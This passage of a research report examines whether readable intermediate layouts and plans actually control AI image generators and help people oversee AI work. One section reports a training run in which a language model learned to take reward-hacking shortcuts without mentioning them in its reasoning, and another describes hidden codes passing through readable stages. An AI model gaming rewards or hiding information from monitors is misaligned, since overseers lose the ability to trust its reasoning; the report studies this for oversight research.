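The edit worked in 75% of cases, with an average spillover of 0.04. To judge whether 0.04 is a lot, the tester can render the unedited layout with different seeds and compare those pictures over the same area. If they differ by 0.20 on average, the edit changes the rest of the poster a fifth as much as a new seed does.

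The average doesn't show what happened with seed 4, where the awning might have lost its stripes. Seed 3 has no spillover only because the renderer ignored the edit. A renderer that ignored every field would have perfect spillover scores, so the two measurements have to be read together.

The SVG version of the poster passes this test trivially, because a browser has no seed and the output is just G(r). Changing `fill="red"` to `fill="blue"` on the date turns the letters blue every time and changes nothing else. A learned renderer has to sample the whole picture again from the edited layout.

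The pixel measure works badly for edits that should change the whole picture. If the user changes the time of day to evening, the light should change on the stall, the fruit and the street. For such edits, a tester could ask a list of questions about both pictures, such as whether the awning still has stripes, and count the answers that changed without a good reason. A person or a vision-language model would have to make these judgments, and either can make mistakes.

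Some spillover can occur before rendering. When a FIBO user types an edit in ordinary words, the model that rewrites the caption may also alter fields the user didn't mention. Comparing the JSON before and after the edit shows exactly what changed, which is an advantage of a readable representation. Only changes that the renderer introduces require comparing the images.

### The evidence from FIBO and ByteDance

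Bria's evidence for FIBO consists of examples. Gutflaish and colleagues edited each of four pictures three times in a row by changing the JSON caption while keeping the seed fixed. In one sequence, a black mug turns white, an apple becomes an orange, and coffee appears in the mug. Other edits change the season, move the camera overhead, or put a knight on a horse.

They say the rest of the picture usually stays the same, but they give no success rate and no figure for unwanted changes elsewhere in the picture. The three-step sequences are slightly stronger evidence than single edits would be, because small unwanted changes could build up, but the team chose which examples to show.

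GenEval roughly measures how often FIBO's pictures match simple requests. FIBO scored 0.90 for colours and 0.80 for position, but only 0.71 for giving two objects the right colours. The benchmark starts from a short prompt, so some errors may come from the model that writes the caption. A picture that matches the request also doesn't prove that a particular field in the caption caused the match.

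ByteDance's evidence is similar. Chen and colleagues start from two scenes, a cluttered desk and a late-night café, and edit an object's position or material, the setting, or the overall style. The renderer had no special training for editing. Most of the edits change one field, but moving an object may also require repositioning whatever was next to it.

That exception points to a general difficulty with single-field edits, since the same fact can appear in several places. ByteDance's schema has an intent field that summarises the picture in a sentence and a relationship field that refers to objects by their bounding boxes. If the user changes the stall's description from oranges to plums, the intent may still mention oranges. If the user moves the date, a relationship may still contain its old coordinates.

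In the schema, a specific field overrides the intent when the two conflict. But a learned renderer would have to learn this rule from examples, and the training descriptions probably contain few conflicts because a model reconciles the evidence before writing each description. An editing program could avoid the problem by updating every field that mentions the changed fact.

ByteDance's repair loop provides some indirect evidence. When a judge finds faults in the picture, the prompter revises the fields and the picture is generated again. When the limit was raised from one round to eight, the average score for structure rose from 7.60 to 8.26 out of 10, and the score for matching the prompt rose from 9.05 to 9.31. This suggests that changing the fields often fixes the faults. But the loop stops at the first picture the judge accepts, so part of the gain could come from having more attempts.

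No outside group appears to have published spillover measurements for either system. The claim that people can edit one part of a picture without changing the rest therefore depends largely on examples the developers selected.

### Drawing the picture one step at a time

Kim, Schlesinger and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Image Generation*, measured causal relevance directly, though in a different kind of system. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turns the prompt into a series of short instructions. An image model, Google's Nano Banana, draws a first picture from the first instruction and then edits it once for each of the others:

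I(1) = generate(P(1))

I(t) = edit(I(t − 1), P(t))

P(t) is the instruction for step t, and I(t) is the picture after that step. For the market poster, the plan might be:

1. Draw grey placeholders for the stall, the headline and the date.
2. Turn the large placeholder into a wooden stall with crates.
3. Add an awning with red and white stripes.
4. Fill the crates with oranges.
5. Replace the other placeholders with HARBOUR MARKET in dark green and 12 June in red.
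6. Paint a street in the background.

A person can read this plan before any drawing starts, and can look at the picture after each step.

Kim and colleagues consider these intermediate pictures readable if each step introduces one distinct visual idea, so that a viewer can tell what the step was for. This is stricter than the definition of legibility at the start of this report, because a clearly worded instruction could still produce a confusing picture.

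They define causal relevance as a contribution to the final image that is demonstrable and lasting. If step 3 adds red stripes and step 6 paints over them, step 3 isn't worth monitoring. The system is designed to prevent this by leaving earlier content unchanged unless the current instruction refers to it.

A vision-language model measured readability by checking whether an attribute was present before and after the step that should add it. The prompts came from T2I-CompBench, a benchmark for generating pictures with several objects and attributes.

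| Attribute | Score before the step | Score after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 13.12 | 88.71 |
| Shape | 59.70 | 81.13 |
| Texture | 8.65 | 74.68 |

Colour and texture were mostly absent until the steps that add them. Shape scored higher from the start because a placeholder already has a rough outline. The test shows that the steps made the intended changes visible, but because it used a model in place of human observers, it doesn't show that people would find the process easy to follow.

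The test of causal relevance changed a colour in one instruction, such as from "red bowl" to "blue bowl". In the original sequences, the judge's score for the new colour was 1.35. With the changed instruction, it rose to 85.32 at that step and 89.52 in the final picture. The edits therefore usually worked, and later steps didn't erase them.

These are good results, but colour is one of the easier attributes to change. Kim and colleagues also had to avoid grey as a new colour, because the judge might have mistaken a placeholder for the finished object. The scores don't account for spillover, so a picture in which the table turned blue along with the bowl could score just as well.

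The results don't necessarily apply to FIBO either, because Nano Banana receives the previous picture and one short instruction, whereas FIBO starts from noise and has to follow about a thousand words at once. Drawing in steps makes control easier but needs a call to the image model for every step.

The method also has trouble with crowded scenes. On ConceptMix, a benchmark that combines up to seven visual concepts in addition to the objects, it scored 82.86 overall, compared with 86.43 for Nano Banana in one pass. Kim and colleagues found that placeholders became ambiguous when objects were close together, and that details meant for one object leaked into others.

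At least the intermediate pictures show where an error began. In one example, the prompt specified four trucks, but five appeared at the placeholder stage. The extra instruction "Delete One Truck" fixed the count before the system added any detail.

### When the renderer ignores a field

A renderer may ignore a field and still produce the requested result. Suppose it draws oranges on 90% of fruit stalls, whatever the description says. If the field specifies oranges, the picture will match it 90% of the time even though the field has no effect. The useful quantity is a difference:

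effect = P(oranges when the field says oranges) − P(oranges when the field says plums)

In this invented case, the effect is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. In the colour test above, the corresponding difference is 89.52 − 1.35, or about 88 points, though these are a judge's scores rather than exact probabilities.

Unusual requests are therefore more informative than typical ones. Gutflaish and colleagues tried prompts for combinations rarely seen in photographs, such as a bear doing a handstand in a park or a woman writing with a dart. In their examples, FIBO draws these scenes as described, while other models often draw the more usual combination instead. They also show that FLUX doesn't reliably keep the background sharp when the prompt asks for it.

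They attribute the difference to gaps in ordinary captions, which FIBO's fixed schema is meant to close. This explanation is plausible, but the examples don't isolate the effect of the captions, because the models also differ in size, data and architecture.

In ByteDance's field ablation, removing the relationship field barely changed the training loss. But the model without the field was trained that way from the start, so it could have learned to get the same information from the boxes. A renderer trained with the field might still depend on it, and finding out would require editing the field in a finished system.

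### When the renderer fills in the gaps

No layout describes everything in a picture, so the seed and the renderer's training determine the rest. Changing the seed while keeping the layout fixed reveals this, because anything that varies between the pictures is something the layout doesn't control.

For an attribute that can be counted, statistics provides an exact way to divide the variation. If a is the number of oranges on the stall, then

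Var(a) = Var(E[a | r]) + E[Var(a | r)]

The first term on the right is the variation between the averages for different layouts, and the second is the variation between seeds for the same layout.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a layout containing the phrase "a few oranges" produces 4 and 6 oranges with two seeds, and one containing "a pile of oranges" produces 18 and 22. The averages are 5 and 20, so the variance between layouts is 56.25. The variances within the layouts are 1 and 4, which average 2.5. The wording therefore accounts for 56.25 out of 58.75, or about 96% of the variation, even though it doesn't specify an exact number. If neither layout specifies the camera angle, any variation in the angle would come almost entirely from the seed.

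Other gaps matter more than the exact number of oranges. FIBO's fields for gender and skin tone can be null. If a caption mentions a shopper but leaves these fields empty, the renderer still has to draw a particular person. An auditor who checked a thousand such captions for bias would find nothing in those fields, though the posters might repeatedly show the same kind of person.

The renderer is also unlikely to fill the gaps in a layout at random. Gutflaish and colleagues point out that developers tune many image models towards average human preferences, which favours popular choices. A reader can see from the layout that a choice was left open, but has to look at the pictures to learn how the renderer tends to make it.

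### When information passes around the readable stage

A readable stage can also mislead when the final output depends on information that people can't see in it. The clearest example is concept bottleneck models, which classify inputs in two steps. One part predicts concepts with human-readable names from the input, and another predicts the answer from those concepts alone. A person should then be able to correct a wrong concept and get a better answer.

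The weakness of this design is called leakage. Imagine a model that has to tell oranges from plums using a single concept, "round". Both fruits are round, so the concept shouldn't help. But the model reports a probability instead of a plain yes or no, and training can take advantage of the decimals:

| Photograph | Probability of "round" | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Orange | 0.98 | Orange |
| Plum | 0.93 | Plum |

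The second part of the model learns to use the score for "round" as a code for the type of fruit, answering "orange" above 0.95 and "plum" below it. Its accuracy could be perfect, but a person reads the explanation "round" in both cases.

Leakage can also make a correction produce a wrong answer. Suppose a user sees that a plum is round and raises the probability of "round" from 0.93 to 1. The concept is now more accurate, but the model's answer changes to "orange".

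Rounding every probability to 0 or 1 removes this particular code. The example model would then have to guess, which would make it obvious that one concept isn't enough. Another remedy is to train the second part on the true concept labels, so it can't learn the code. Both remedies can reduce accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. Even yes-or-no concepts can carry hidden information when there are many of them and both parts train together, since ten such concepts have 1,024 possible combinations.

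A layout contains coordinates as well as text, and the coordinates could carry a code in the same way. ByteDance's boxes use whole numbers from 0 to 999. If the last digit of each number were free to vary, the four numbers in one box could encode any one of 10,000 messages, and a reader would see only a shift of less than 1% of the picture's width or height.

There is no evidence that any image system does this. ByteDance's training also makes it less likely, because the renderer first learns from descriptions of real images and then stays fixed while the prompter trains. This gives the two models little opportunity to develop a private code. The prompter could still learn wording that this renderer responds to in ways people wouldn't expect.

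A simpler route is for the renderer to receive something besides the layout. If it also reads the user's request u, the output is really

x = G(r, u, s)

Someone might delete the oranges from the layout and still get them because the request mentions them. A test for this is to change the request while keeping the layout and seed fixed. If the layout controls the output, the picture should stay the same. FIBO's published code passes this test by design when it generates an image, since the renderer receives only the caption. A system that also receives an earlier picture, as Reve's can during editing, gains useful information, but its layout no longer fully determines the new picture.

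### When training discourages honest text

Training can also weaken the link between a readable text and what a model does. The evidence comes from language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

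In a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%.

If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there would be 126 by the end. Silent shortcuts would rise from about 11 to about 46. Someone who monitored only the reasoning could have concluded from its vocabulary that the model was behaving better.

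In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking were about as frequent at the end as at the beginning. This supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the change. The evidence is limited, however, because Google analysed an existing small run that wasn't part of any production model. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

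The finding doesn't transfer directly to layouts. A language model can reach an answer without writing down how it did so, but FIBO's renderer gets its instructions only from the caption. Still, a similar problem could arise if a company penalised its prompter for mentioning certain content. The prompter might learn to leave that content out of the layout when the renderer would draw it anyway. An audit of the layouts would then find less of the content, even though the pictures hadn't changed. It would be safer to base the penalty on the pictures and use the layouts only as a record.

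### The case for checkpoints that people can change

Some researchers want to build readable stages into AI models in general. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, argues that most current interpretability research explains a trained model from the outside, often after it has produced its output. If an agent has already sent a payment, an explanation comes too late to prevent it.

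Yang's alternative is generative interpretability. A model is interpretable in this sense if it produces intermediate states, called checkpoints, that people can understand without additional tools and edit to change what follows. Yang compares approaches by when their readable states become available and where in the model they occur.

| Approach | When people can read it | Where |
|---|---|---|
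| Decision trees and other simple models | Before the model runs | Throughout the model |
| Neuro-symbolic models | While it runs | Several points inside |
| Concept bottleneck models | While it runs | One point inside |
| Language models with written reasoning | While it runs | Input and output only |
| Tools that analyse a trained model | After it has run | Outside the model |

Neuro-symbolic models combine neural networks with explicit symbols or rules. In Yang's example, a customer-service system works out a refund in several steps, and a person or program can inspect and correct the amount before the company pays it.

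Yang argues that a single checkpoint isn't enough, because it can't show which part of a longer computation caused an error. But making the whole model readable, by requiring every direction to have one clear meaning, would give up most of its capacity to store concepts. A space with d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. Language models use these extra directions to store far more concepts than they have dimensions.

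This is an argument rather than an experimental result. Yang acknowledges that nobody knows how to build a symbolic system as broad as a general language model. Image generation is easier in this respect, because a list of objects, positions and colours covers much of what people want to control.

A layout can be checked at one point, between the prompter and the renderer. Yang would consider a single check too weak, but it is enough to tell which of the two models made a mistake. If the user asked for oranges and got plums, the layout shows whether the prompter wrote "plums" or the renderer drew the wrong fruit. The layout can't be used to locate the mistake more precisely than that. The step-by-step plans from Kim and colleagues can be checked at more points, which can narrow the search to a single edit.

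The requirement that changes have an effect "by construction" is harder to satisfy. If a model's later stages use a checkpoint as input, changing the checkpoint will change the calculation, but the output may not change in the way people wanted. When "oranges" becomes "plums", FIBO's renderer will process different numbers, but it may still draw oranges, or it may draw plums and also alter the awning. The design can make control possible with a learned renderer, but only tests can show how reliable that control is.

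### What was decided, but not why

Even a layout that fully controls the picture doesn't explain the system's choices. It can show that the stallholder is a man, for example, but not why the system made him one. Someone can correct the poster without knowing the reason, but someone investigating bias or a repeated error may need it.

Generative interpretability doesn't fully answer this objection. In Yang's account, neural networks fill in the values at each checkpoint, and how they calculate those values remains opaque. Adding checkpoints would break the process into smaller decisions, but each decision would still be unexplained.

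A prompter's written reasoning may not explain why it specifies a particular detail. ByteDance's prompter learned to reason from examples written by a model that could already see the image. When that model wrote an argument for a striped awning, the stripes were already visible in the image.

To limit the damage, Chen and colleagues told this model to give its reasons before its conclusions. The Gemini filter described earlier also checked for justifications added after the conclusions, rejecting examples with major problems but allowing minor ones. The most common fault, found in 71.9% of the rejected examples, was a specific detail with no support in the request.

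The filter improves the arguments, but it can't show how the prompter makes its choices. A prompter trained on these examples learns to write a sensible case for striped awnings. It might have chosen stripes for the reasons it gives, or because striped awnings were common in its training data.

Varying the prompt can partly answer this question. A researcher could ask for markets in fifty cities, keeping the rest of the prompt the same, and count which fruits and which kinds of stallholder appear in the layouts. If the fruit changes with the city but the stallholder is nearly always a man, the researcher has learned something about what causes each choice without reading any vectors. The same experiment would work with finished pictures, but someone would have to render and label each one. A short program can count the fields in the layouts before the system draws anything.

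## Do people work better when they can see and edit the plan?

A readable plan may help people feel more in control, produce better work, catch more mistakes or finish sooner. Studies of new interfaces often focus on how people feel, which is easy to ask about but can improve without any change in the work.

### Eight professionals and an editable plan

reComposer, a research system from Apple and Tufts University, turns an image request into a set of decisions that the user can edit. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *RECOMPOSER*, describe a process that would work like this for the market poster:

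1. A planning agent asks about details the request leaves open, such as whether the market is indoors. It also lists what it will assume if the user doesn't answer.
2. The agent divides the request into plan elements, such as subject, composition, palette and typography. Each has a suitable editor, so the user can drag boxes to change the composition or pick colours for the palette.
3. The user sets the influence of each element to none, guide, strong or locked.
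4. reComposer combines the elements into one prompt of text, coordinates and preview images, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image draws the poster.

The influence setting is part of the prompt, so "locked" is a firm instruction to the image model rather than a guarantee.

Eight people who make images at work, including designers, an account manager and a machine-learning engineer, each brought a real task to a session of about an hour. Each worked on the task in both reComposer and a chat interface, in an order that varied between participants.

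The eight participants reported more control and ownership with reComposer, and six wanted to use it professionally. One said that existing tools felt like "doing surgery with boxing gloves on". Six used the planner to correct the model's assumptions before it drew anything. In the chat interface, a marketing manager who wanted a clay style forgot to ask for it, got a different style, and didn't notice until the researchers mentioned it.

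Participants made an average of 11.4 edits with reComposer and 4.8 with chat. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people kept refining their images. But more edits could mean that the images needed more fixing, and nobody rated the finished images.

Even with ratings, eight people would be too few to show reliably which tool produces better images. If judges had picked the better of each participant's two images and the tools were equally good, at least seven of the eight choices would favour the same tool about 7% of the time, so only a unanimous result would meet the usual 5% threshold. If reComposer really produced the better image 75% of the time, it would win all eight comparisons only about 10% of the time (0.75⁸). An 80% chance of detecting a smaller advantage, such as winning 60% of comparisons, would require roughly 190 pairs.

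The participants also came from the researchers' organisation and were using the system for the first time, so some of their enthusiasm may reflect goodwill or novelty.

Li and colleagues tested image quality without users by letting reComposer make every decision itself. On GenAI-Bench, which measures how well images match their prompts, it scored 0.884, while the same image model given the original prompt scored 0.883. On the broader Qwen-Image-Bench, the plan lowered the score from 60.2 to 56.9. Many of the failures involved lettering, because placeholder text from the previews sometimes ended up in the final image. A user would probably correct such text in the plan, so these scores may understate the system's normal performance. Still, adding a plan didn't improve the images by itself, which suggests that the benefit comes from the user's changes.

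### Confirming a plan before the slides change

ECHO applies a similar idea to presentations. The user can click on an element and type an instruction, and the system responds with a written explanation and a JSON list of operations. It changes nothing until the user confirms the plan. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 14 people to make a five-slide academic presentation twice, once with ECHO and once with PowerPoint and a separate ChatGPT window.

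| Measure | PowerPoint and ChatGPT | ECHO |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 17.8 minutes | 13.2 minutes |
| Overall workload, out of 100 | 82.6 | 65.4 |
| Frustration, out of 100 | 78.5 | 48.3 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 52.3 | 78.6 |

The time saving is substantial, but the confirmation step may not have caused it. ECHO also lets people select elements directly, remembers their style and applies templates to many slides at once. Participants credited the style memory and templates for the faster work. Testing the plan's contribution would require a version of ECHO that makes the same changes without asking for confirmation.

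Fu and colleagues report overall workload scores of 82.6 for the usual tools and 65.4 for ECHO, but the questionnaire's six component scores average 73.1 and 58.7. Workload is about 20% lower with ECHO either way, so the discrepancy doesn't reverse the result, but it is a reason to treat the exact numbers cautiously.

Participants confirmed 81.3% of the plans. Fu and colleagues see this as evidence that ECHO's plans usually matched what people wanted. The figure could also be this high if people clicked "confirm" without reading, though at least one participant reported checking every operation. The researchers didn't plant errors in the plans, so the study can't show how many mistakes people catch at the confirmation step. Nobody independently rated the participants' slides.

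### Editing good plans and bad ones

A much larger experiment, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), tested whether people improve an agent's plan when they can edit it. Its 248 participants worked on six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm or booking a flight, in a simulated environment. An agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a step-by-step plan for each task and then carried it out. Three of the plans were correct and three had flaws.

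The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group could edit the plan, another could approve or correct each action as the agent worked, a third could do both, and the last could do neither. The table gives the percentage of tasks that ended with the right result.

| Task | Original plan | Neither | Edit plan | Supervise actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0 | 10 | 0 | 13 |
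| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78 | 66 | 72 | 75 |
| TV repair booking | Flawed | 44 | 36 | 42 | 52 |
| Alarm | Correct | 95 | 75 | 89 | 82 |
| Flight booking | Correct | 98 | 92 | 91 | 90 |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 6 | 3 | 23 | 22 |
| Average | | 54 | 47 | 53 | 56 |

The currency task shows how editing can help. The plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it always skipped a transaction. People who could edit the plan could split the step with a button, but few of them fixed the problem well enough to get the right result.

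Editing also damaged plans that were already correct. On a five-point quality scale, all three correct plans started at 5 and averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing. Success on the alarm task fell significantly as a result. Across the experiment, people deleted steps 394 times but added them only 183 times, and some complained that the plans were too detailed. They may have removed details the agent needed.

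Whether editing is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the plans are wrong. If f is the share of flawed plans, editing improves the average result when

f · gain on flawed plans > (1 − f) · loss on correct plans

In the groups that didn't supervise the actions, editing added 10 percentage points on the currency task and subtracted 20 on the alarm task. If editing a flawed plan gains 10 points and editing a good one loses 20, more than two thirds of plans would have to be flawed for editing to help overall. This threshold is only an illustration, because it uses the tasks where editing helped most and hurt most. But newer agents make fewer planning mistakes than GPT-3.5-turbo, so editors have fewer flaws to fix and are more likely to be changing a plan that was already good.

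Participants were also poor at recognising bad plans. Between 79% and 97% of those who couldn't edit trusted each flawed plan to produce the right outcome, and being able to edit didn't make people's trust more accurate. One participant wrote that they "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

Editing increased mental demand and frustration and lowered people's confidence in the plans. The group that could both edit and supervise took longer, and the researchers paid its members for 10 minutes more than the estimated 30.

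Supervising the agent's actions helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request. A person reading the plan couldn't have caught that mistake because the agent hadn't made it yet. Similarly, a user can't tell from a poster's layout that the renderer will misspell the headline.

### Correcting a database query in plain English

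Editing worked much better in a study of database queries. SQL is the standard language for querying databases, and many people who need data can't read it. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*, built a system called STEPS that translates a generated query into plain English. Someone who asks which fruit stalls took more than £500 might get this query:

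```sql
SELECT name FROM stalls WHERE sales > 500
```

STEPS would explain it roughly as follows:

1. Use the table of stalls.
2. Keep the records where sales are greater than 500.
3. Return the name.

The query includes every kind of stall because it lacks a condition on type, and the omission is easy to see in the second step. The user can add "and the type is fruit" to that step. STEPS then rewrites only the corresponding part of the query.

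Twenty-four people used STEPS and two earlier systems, DIY and MISP, with 10 minutes and eight tasks for each system. DIY lets users correct a query through drop-down menus, and MISP asks them yes-or-no questions.

| System | Tasks completed | Completed correctly | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISP | 3.0 | 1.7 | 57% |
| DIY | 5.4 | 3.5 | 68% |
| STEPS | 6.7 | 5.7 | 86% |

People worked faster with STEPS and got more answers right. They also felt more confident and reported less mental effort. The ten participants who had never used SQL did about as well as the more experienced ones.

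Tian and colleagues also report 97.9% accuracy on a standard benchmark, but that figure comes from a simulated user that knows the right answer and finds every mistake. With real people, about one in seven completed queries was still wrong. The study doesn't separate the benefit of reading the explanation from that of editing it, because everyone who saw the explanation could also edit it.

Several differences may explain why editing helped more here than in the experiment with everyday tasks. STEPS produces its explanation from the query by fixed rules, so the text describes what the query does. Each edit affects a known part of the query, and the user can run the new version and look at the result. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, people couldn't tell in advance how the agent would turn a step into an action, and couldn't return to the plan once the agent started. An image layout falls in between,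 since users can render the edited version and look at it, but the edit may also change the rest of the picture.

### Finding mistakes in a plan

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people rely too much on AI-written plans. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks. The researchers planted a wrong step in one plan, left a necessary step out of another, and added irrelevant steps to a third. Each error carried over into the draft.

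Participants judged whether the work was ready, completed an exercise, and then judged it again. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four versions of the exercise:

- Identify an assumption behind a step in the plan.
- Choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed.
- Do both exercises.
- Click a "Proceed" button, with no exercise.

Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase mental effort. Combining it with the what-if question was no better and may have been worse. But participants found the what-if question more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking its users would have picked the less effective one.

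Reading a list of assumptions may not work as well as having to think of them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. With the usual display of an agent's steps and summaries, participants missed small errors that had important effects. The two experiments used different tasks, so they don't directly compare listing assumptions with asking for them. The same concern may still apply to reComposer, whose planner lists assumptions for the user. Its participants corrected some of them, but nobody measured how many unwanted ones they missed.

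People may not notice when they have stopped checking. In a preliminary study of 12 people's everyday AI use, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users were often unaware of their lapses in oversight. A questionnaire about control can't detect lapses that users don't notice.

Showing people more of an agent's work also doesn't guarantee that they can correct its mistakes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight methods for agents that operate computers. The choice of method had more effect on how often users encountered problematic actions than on their ability to correct them.

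### When a visible formula makes errors harder to spot

The clearest evidence that transparency can backfire comes from experiments with a much simpler kind of model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a model. Some participants saw the model's formula, which multiplied features such as floor area by fixed amounts and added the results, while others saw a black box. Everyone got the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation. The four experiments included 3,800 people, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

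The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. This worked well for ordinary apartments but badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, where the bathrooms added $1.05 million. Someone who could see the formula had all the information needed to spot the problem.

In the first experiment, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those who saw the black box. The same thing happened in the second experiment, where prices were scaled down to typical American levels. A formula with only two features helped people predict the model's output, but they were no better at deciding when to follow the model.

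The effect disappeared in the third experiment, in which people estimated every price themselves before they knew there would be a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula's details had distracted people from the strange combination of rooms, and that making their own estimates first had drawn their attention to it. They tested this in the fourth experiment by warning some participants about unusual apartments. Among participants who weren't warned, those who saw the formula corrected the model less than those who didn't, as before. The warning made both groups correct the model more, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

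These results don't show that layouts make people worse at checking images. The participants couldn't edit the formula, and a formula shows how a model calculates a number, whereas a layout describes what a picture will contain. But a long layout could distract people in a similar way, especially if only one of its hundreds of details is wrong.

Both remedies would be easy to try with image generators. A program could flag unusual entries in a layout, such as a date in the past or a headline that extends beyond the canvas. Users could also write down their essential requirements before they see a plan or a picture. The marketing manager in the reComposer study could then have checked the image against a list that included "clay style".

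## How hard are these structures to read, and can the reading tools be trusted?

People can quickly check a poster against a few written requirements, such as its wording and style. To approve the full description behind the poster, they have to read several hundred words and work out how the parts fit together, and most would want a tool to help. Anyone who needs another program to understand the structure has to trust that program too, which is a serious objection to calling such systems transparent. Yang's checkpoints must be understandable without additional tools, so a structure like this would not qualify.

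### Four minutes per picture

The captions in FIBO average 1,160 tokens and can reach 1,800. FIBO's developers, Gutflaish and colleagues, concede that users can't be expected to write them and that people "struggle to parse" descriptions of this length. They call the caption "machine-readable", a more modest claim than calling it human-readable.

The table gives estimated reading times for these descriptions, based on 0.75 words per token and 240 words per minute, a normal speed for prose.

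| Description | Tokens | Words | Time for one image | Time for 200 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, base fields only | 447 | 335 | 1.4 minutes | 4.7 hours |
| FIBO, average | 1,160 | 870 | 3.6 minutes | 12.1 hours |
| ByteDance, all fields | 1,374 | 1,030 | 4.3 minutes | 14.3 hours |
| FIBO, longest | 1,800 | 1,350 | 5.6 minutes | 18.8 hours |

These figures are rough, since readers can skip brackets and field names but may take longer over disconnected facts than over a story. They also cover only one reading and include no time for comparing parts of the description.

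Comparing the regions of a layout could take much longer than reading them. A layout with 40 regions and 8 fields per region has 320 values to read. The number of pairs among n regions is n(n − 1)/2, so 40 regions make 780 pairs, while the market poster's four regions make six. At five seconds each, 780 comparisons would take 65 minutes. Most pairs don't matter, but in some, the boxes may overlap where they shouldn't or the descriptions may contradict each other.

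Few users need to do all this. Someone who wants to move the date only has to find one field. But people who must vouch for the whole picture, such as a client approving an advertisement, do have to, because they can't know in advance which fields are safe to skip.

### Clear lines, unclear whole

A person may understand every line of a text but still not know what it describes. The blog post *Format Transparency* gives an extreme example in which a small heart is stored as PPM, an image format that lists pixels as plain numbers. Anyone who knows the format can read 220 38 38 as red, but few people could recognise a heart in 256 such triples.

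The post distinguishes source transparency, how easily a reader can interpret the raw file, from rendered transparency, how easily a person can understand the file in its intended viewer. HTML has both, because language models read the source easily and people read the finished page, though people find the raw tags harder to read. Similarly, a thousand-word JSON caption may suit an image model much better than the person supervising the model.

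Some layout errors become visible only when a reader compares several fields. Suppose the market poster's lighting field specifies midday sun, the stall has a glowing lantern, and the background is a dark street. Each phrase is sensible on its own, but together they don't describe a single scene.

*Cognitive Dimensions of Information Artefacts* (Green and Blackwell, 1998) describes a framework for discussing problems like these. People use its roughly thirteen dimensions to judge how well a notation and its editing tools suit a task. Two of the dimensions apply especially well to layouts.

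A hidden dependency exists when one part relies on another but the notation doesn't fully show the connection. In a spreadsheet, the formula for a total lists the cells it uses, but those cells don't show that the total depends on them. FIBO's captions can have the same problem. If the stall's entry places it "above the date", nothing in the date's entry shows this, so a user who moves the date to the top has to search the other entries for references to it. Green and Blackwell call this effort the search cost, and it rises as the chains of references grow longer and branch more.

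Viscosity, or resistance to change, takes two forms, and the market poster can have both. When the stall moved down by 60 pixels, the awning's box also had to change, which is knock-on viscosity. Renaming "oranges" in twelve separate entries would be repetition viscosity, because one intended change takes twelve edits.

Reducing viscosity can make the text harder to read. If a layout measured each box from the corner of its parent, moving the stall would take one edit. But to find the top of a crate listed at 300 pixels, a reader would need to add the stall's position, 330, to get 630. Each further level of nesting would require another addition.

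Green and Blackwell caution against trying to remove every hidden dependency. Spreadsheets are full of them and remain very popular because people can get ideas down quickly. Hidden dependencies are tolerable while someone is exploring a small design, but harmful when someone has to modify an existing one. The same layout could therefore suit a designer making a first draft and frustrate a colleague who has to correct it later.

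### Node graphs that experienced users misread

ComfyUI, a popular program for building image-generation workflows, represents each one as a graph. Boxes called nodes load a model, encode the prompt, remove noise or decode the latent, and wires carry the results between them. The graph describes how to make the picture, unlike a layout, which describes what the picture should contain. The wires show one kind of dependency, since anyone can follow a value back to the node that produced it.

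These graphs can become very large. ComfyUI's *Subgraph Official Release! Making Complex Workflows Clean and Efficient* mentions workflows with "dozens or even hundreds of nodes". *Knowledge-Centric Agents for Workflow Generation in ComfyUI* (2026) attributes the demand for automated workflow design to this complexity, and *ComfyUI-Copilot* (2025) notes that even experienced users need substantial expertise to debug a graph. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in reComposer by leaving out connectors between plan elements. The plan is easier to look at, but it doesn't show which elements depend on each other.

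A ComfyUI wire labelled LATENT also doesn't specify how many channels the latent has or which model it belongs to. *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* (Ma, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two generations of Stable Diffusion. Both use latents with four channels, so a decoder from one will accept a latent from the other. The graph looks correct and runs without an error, but the picture's colours are wrong.

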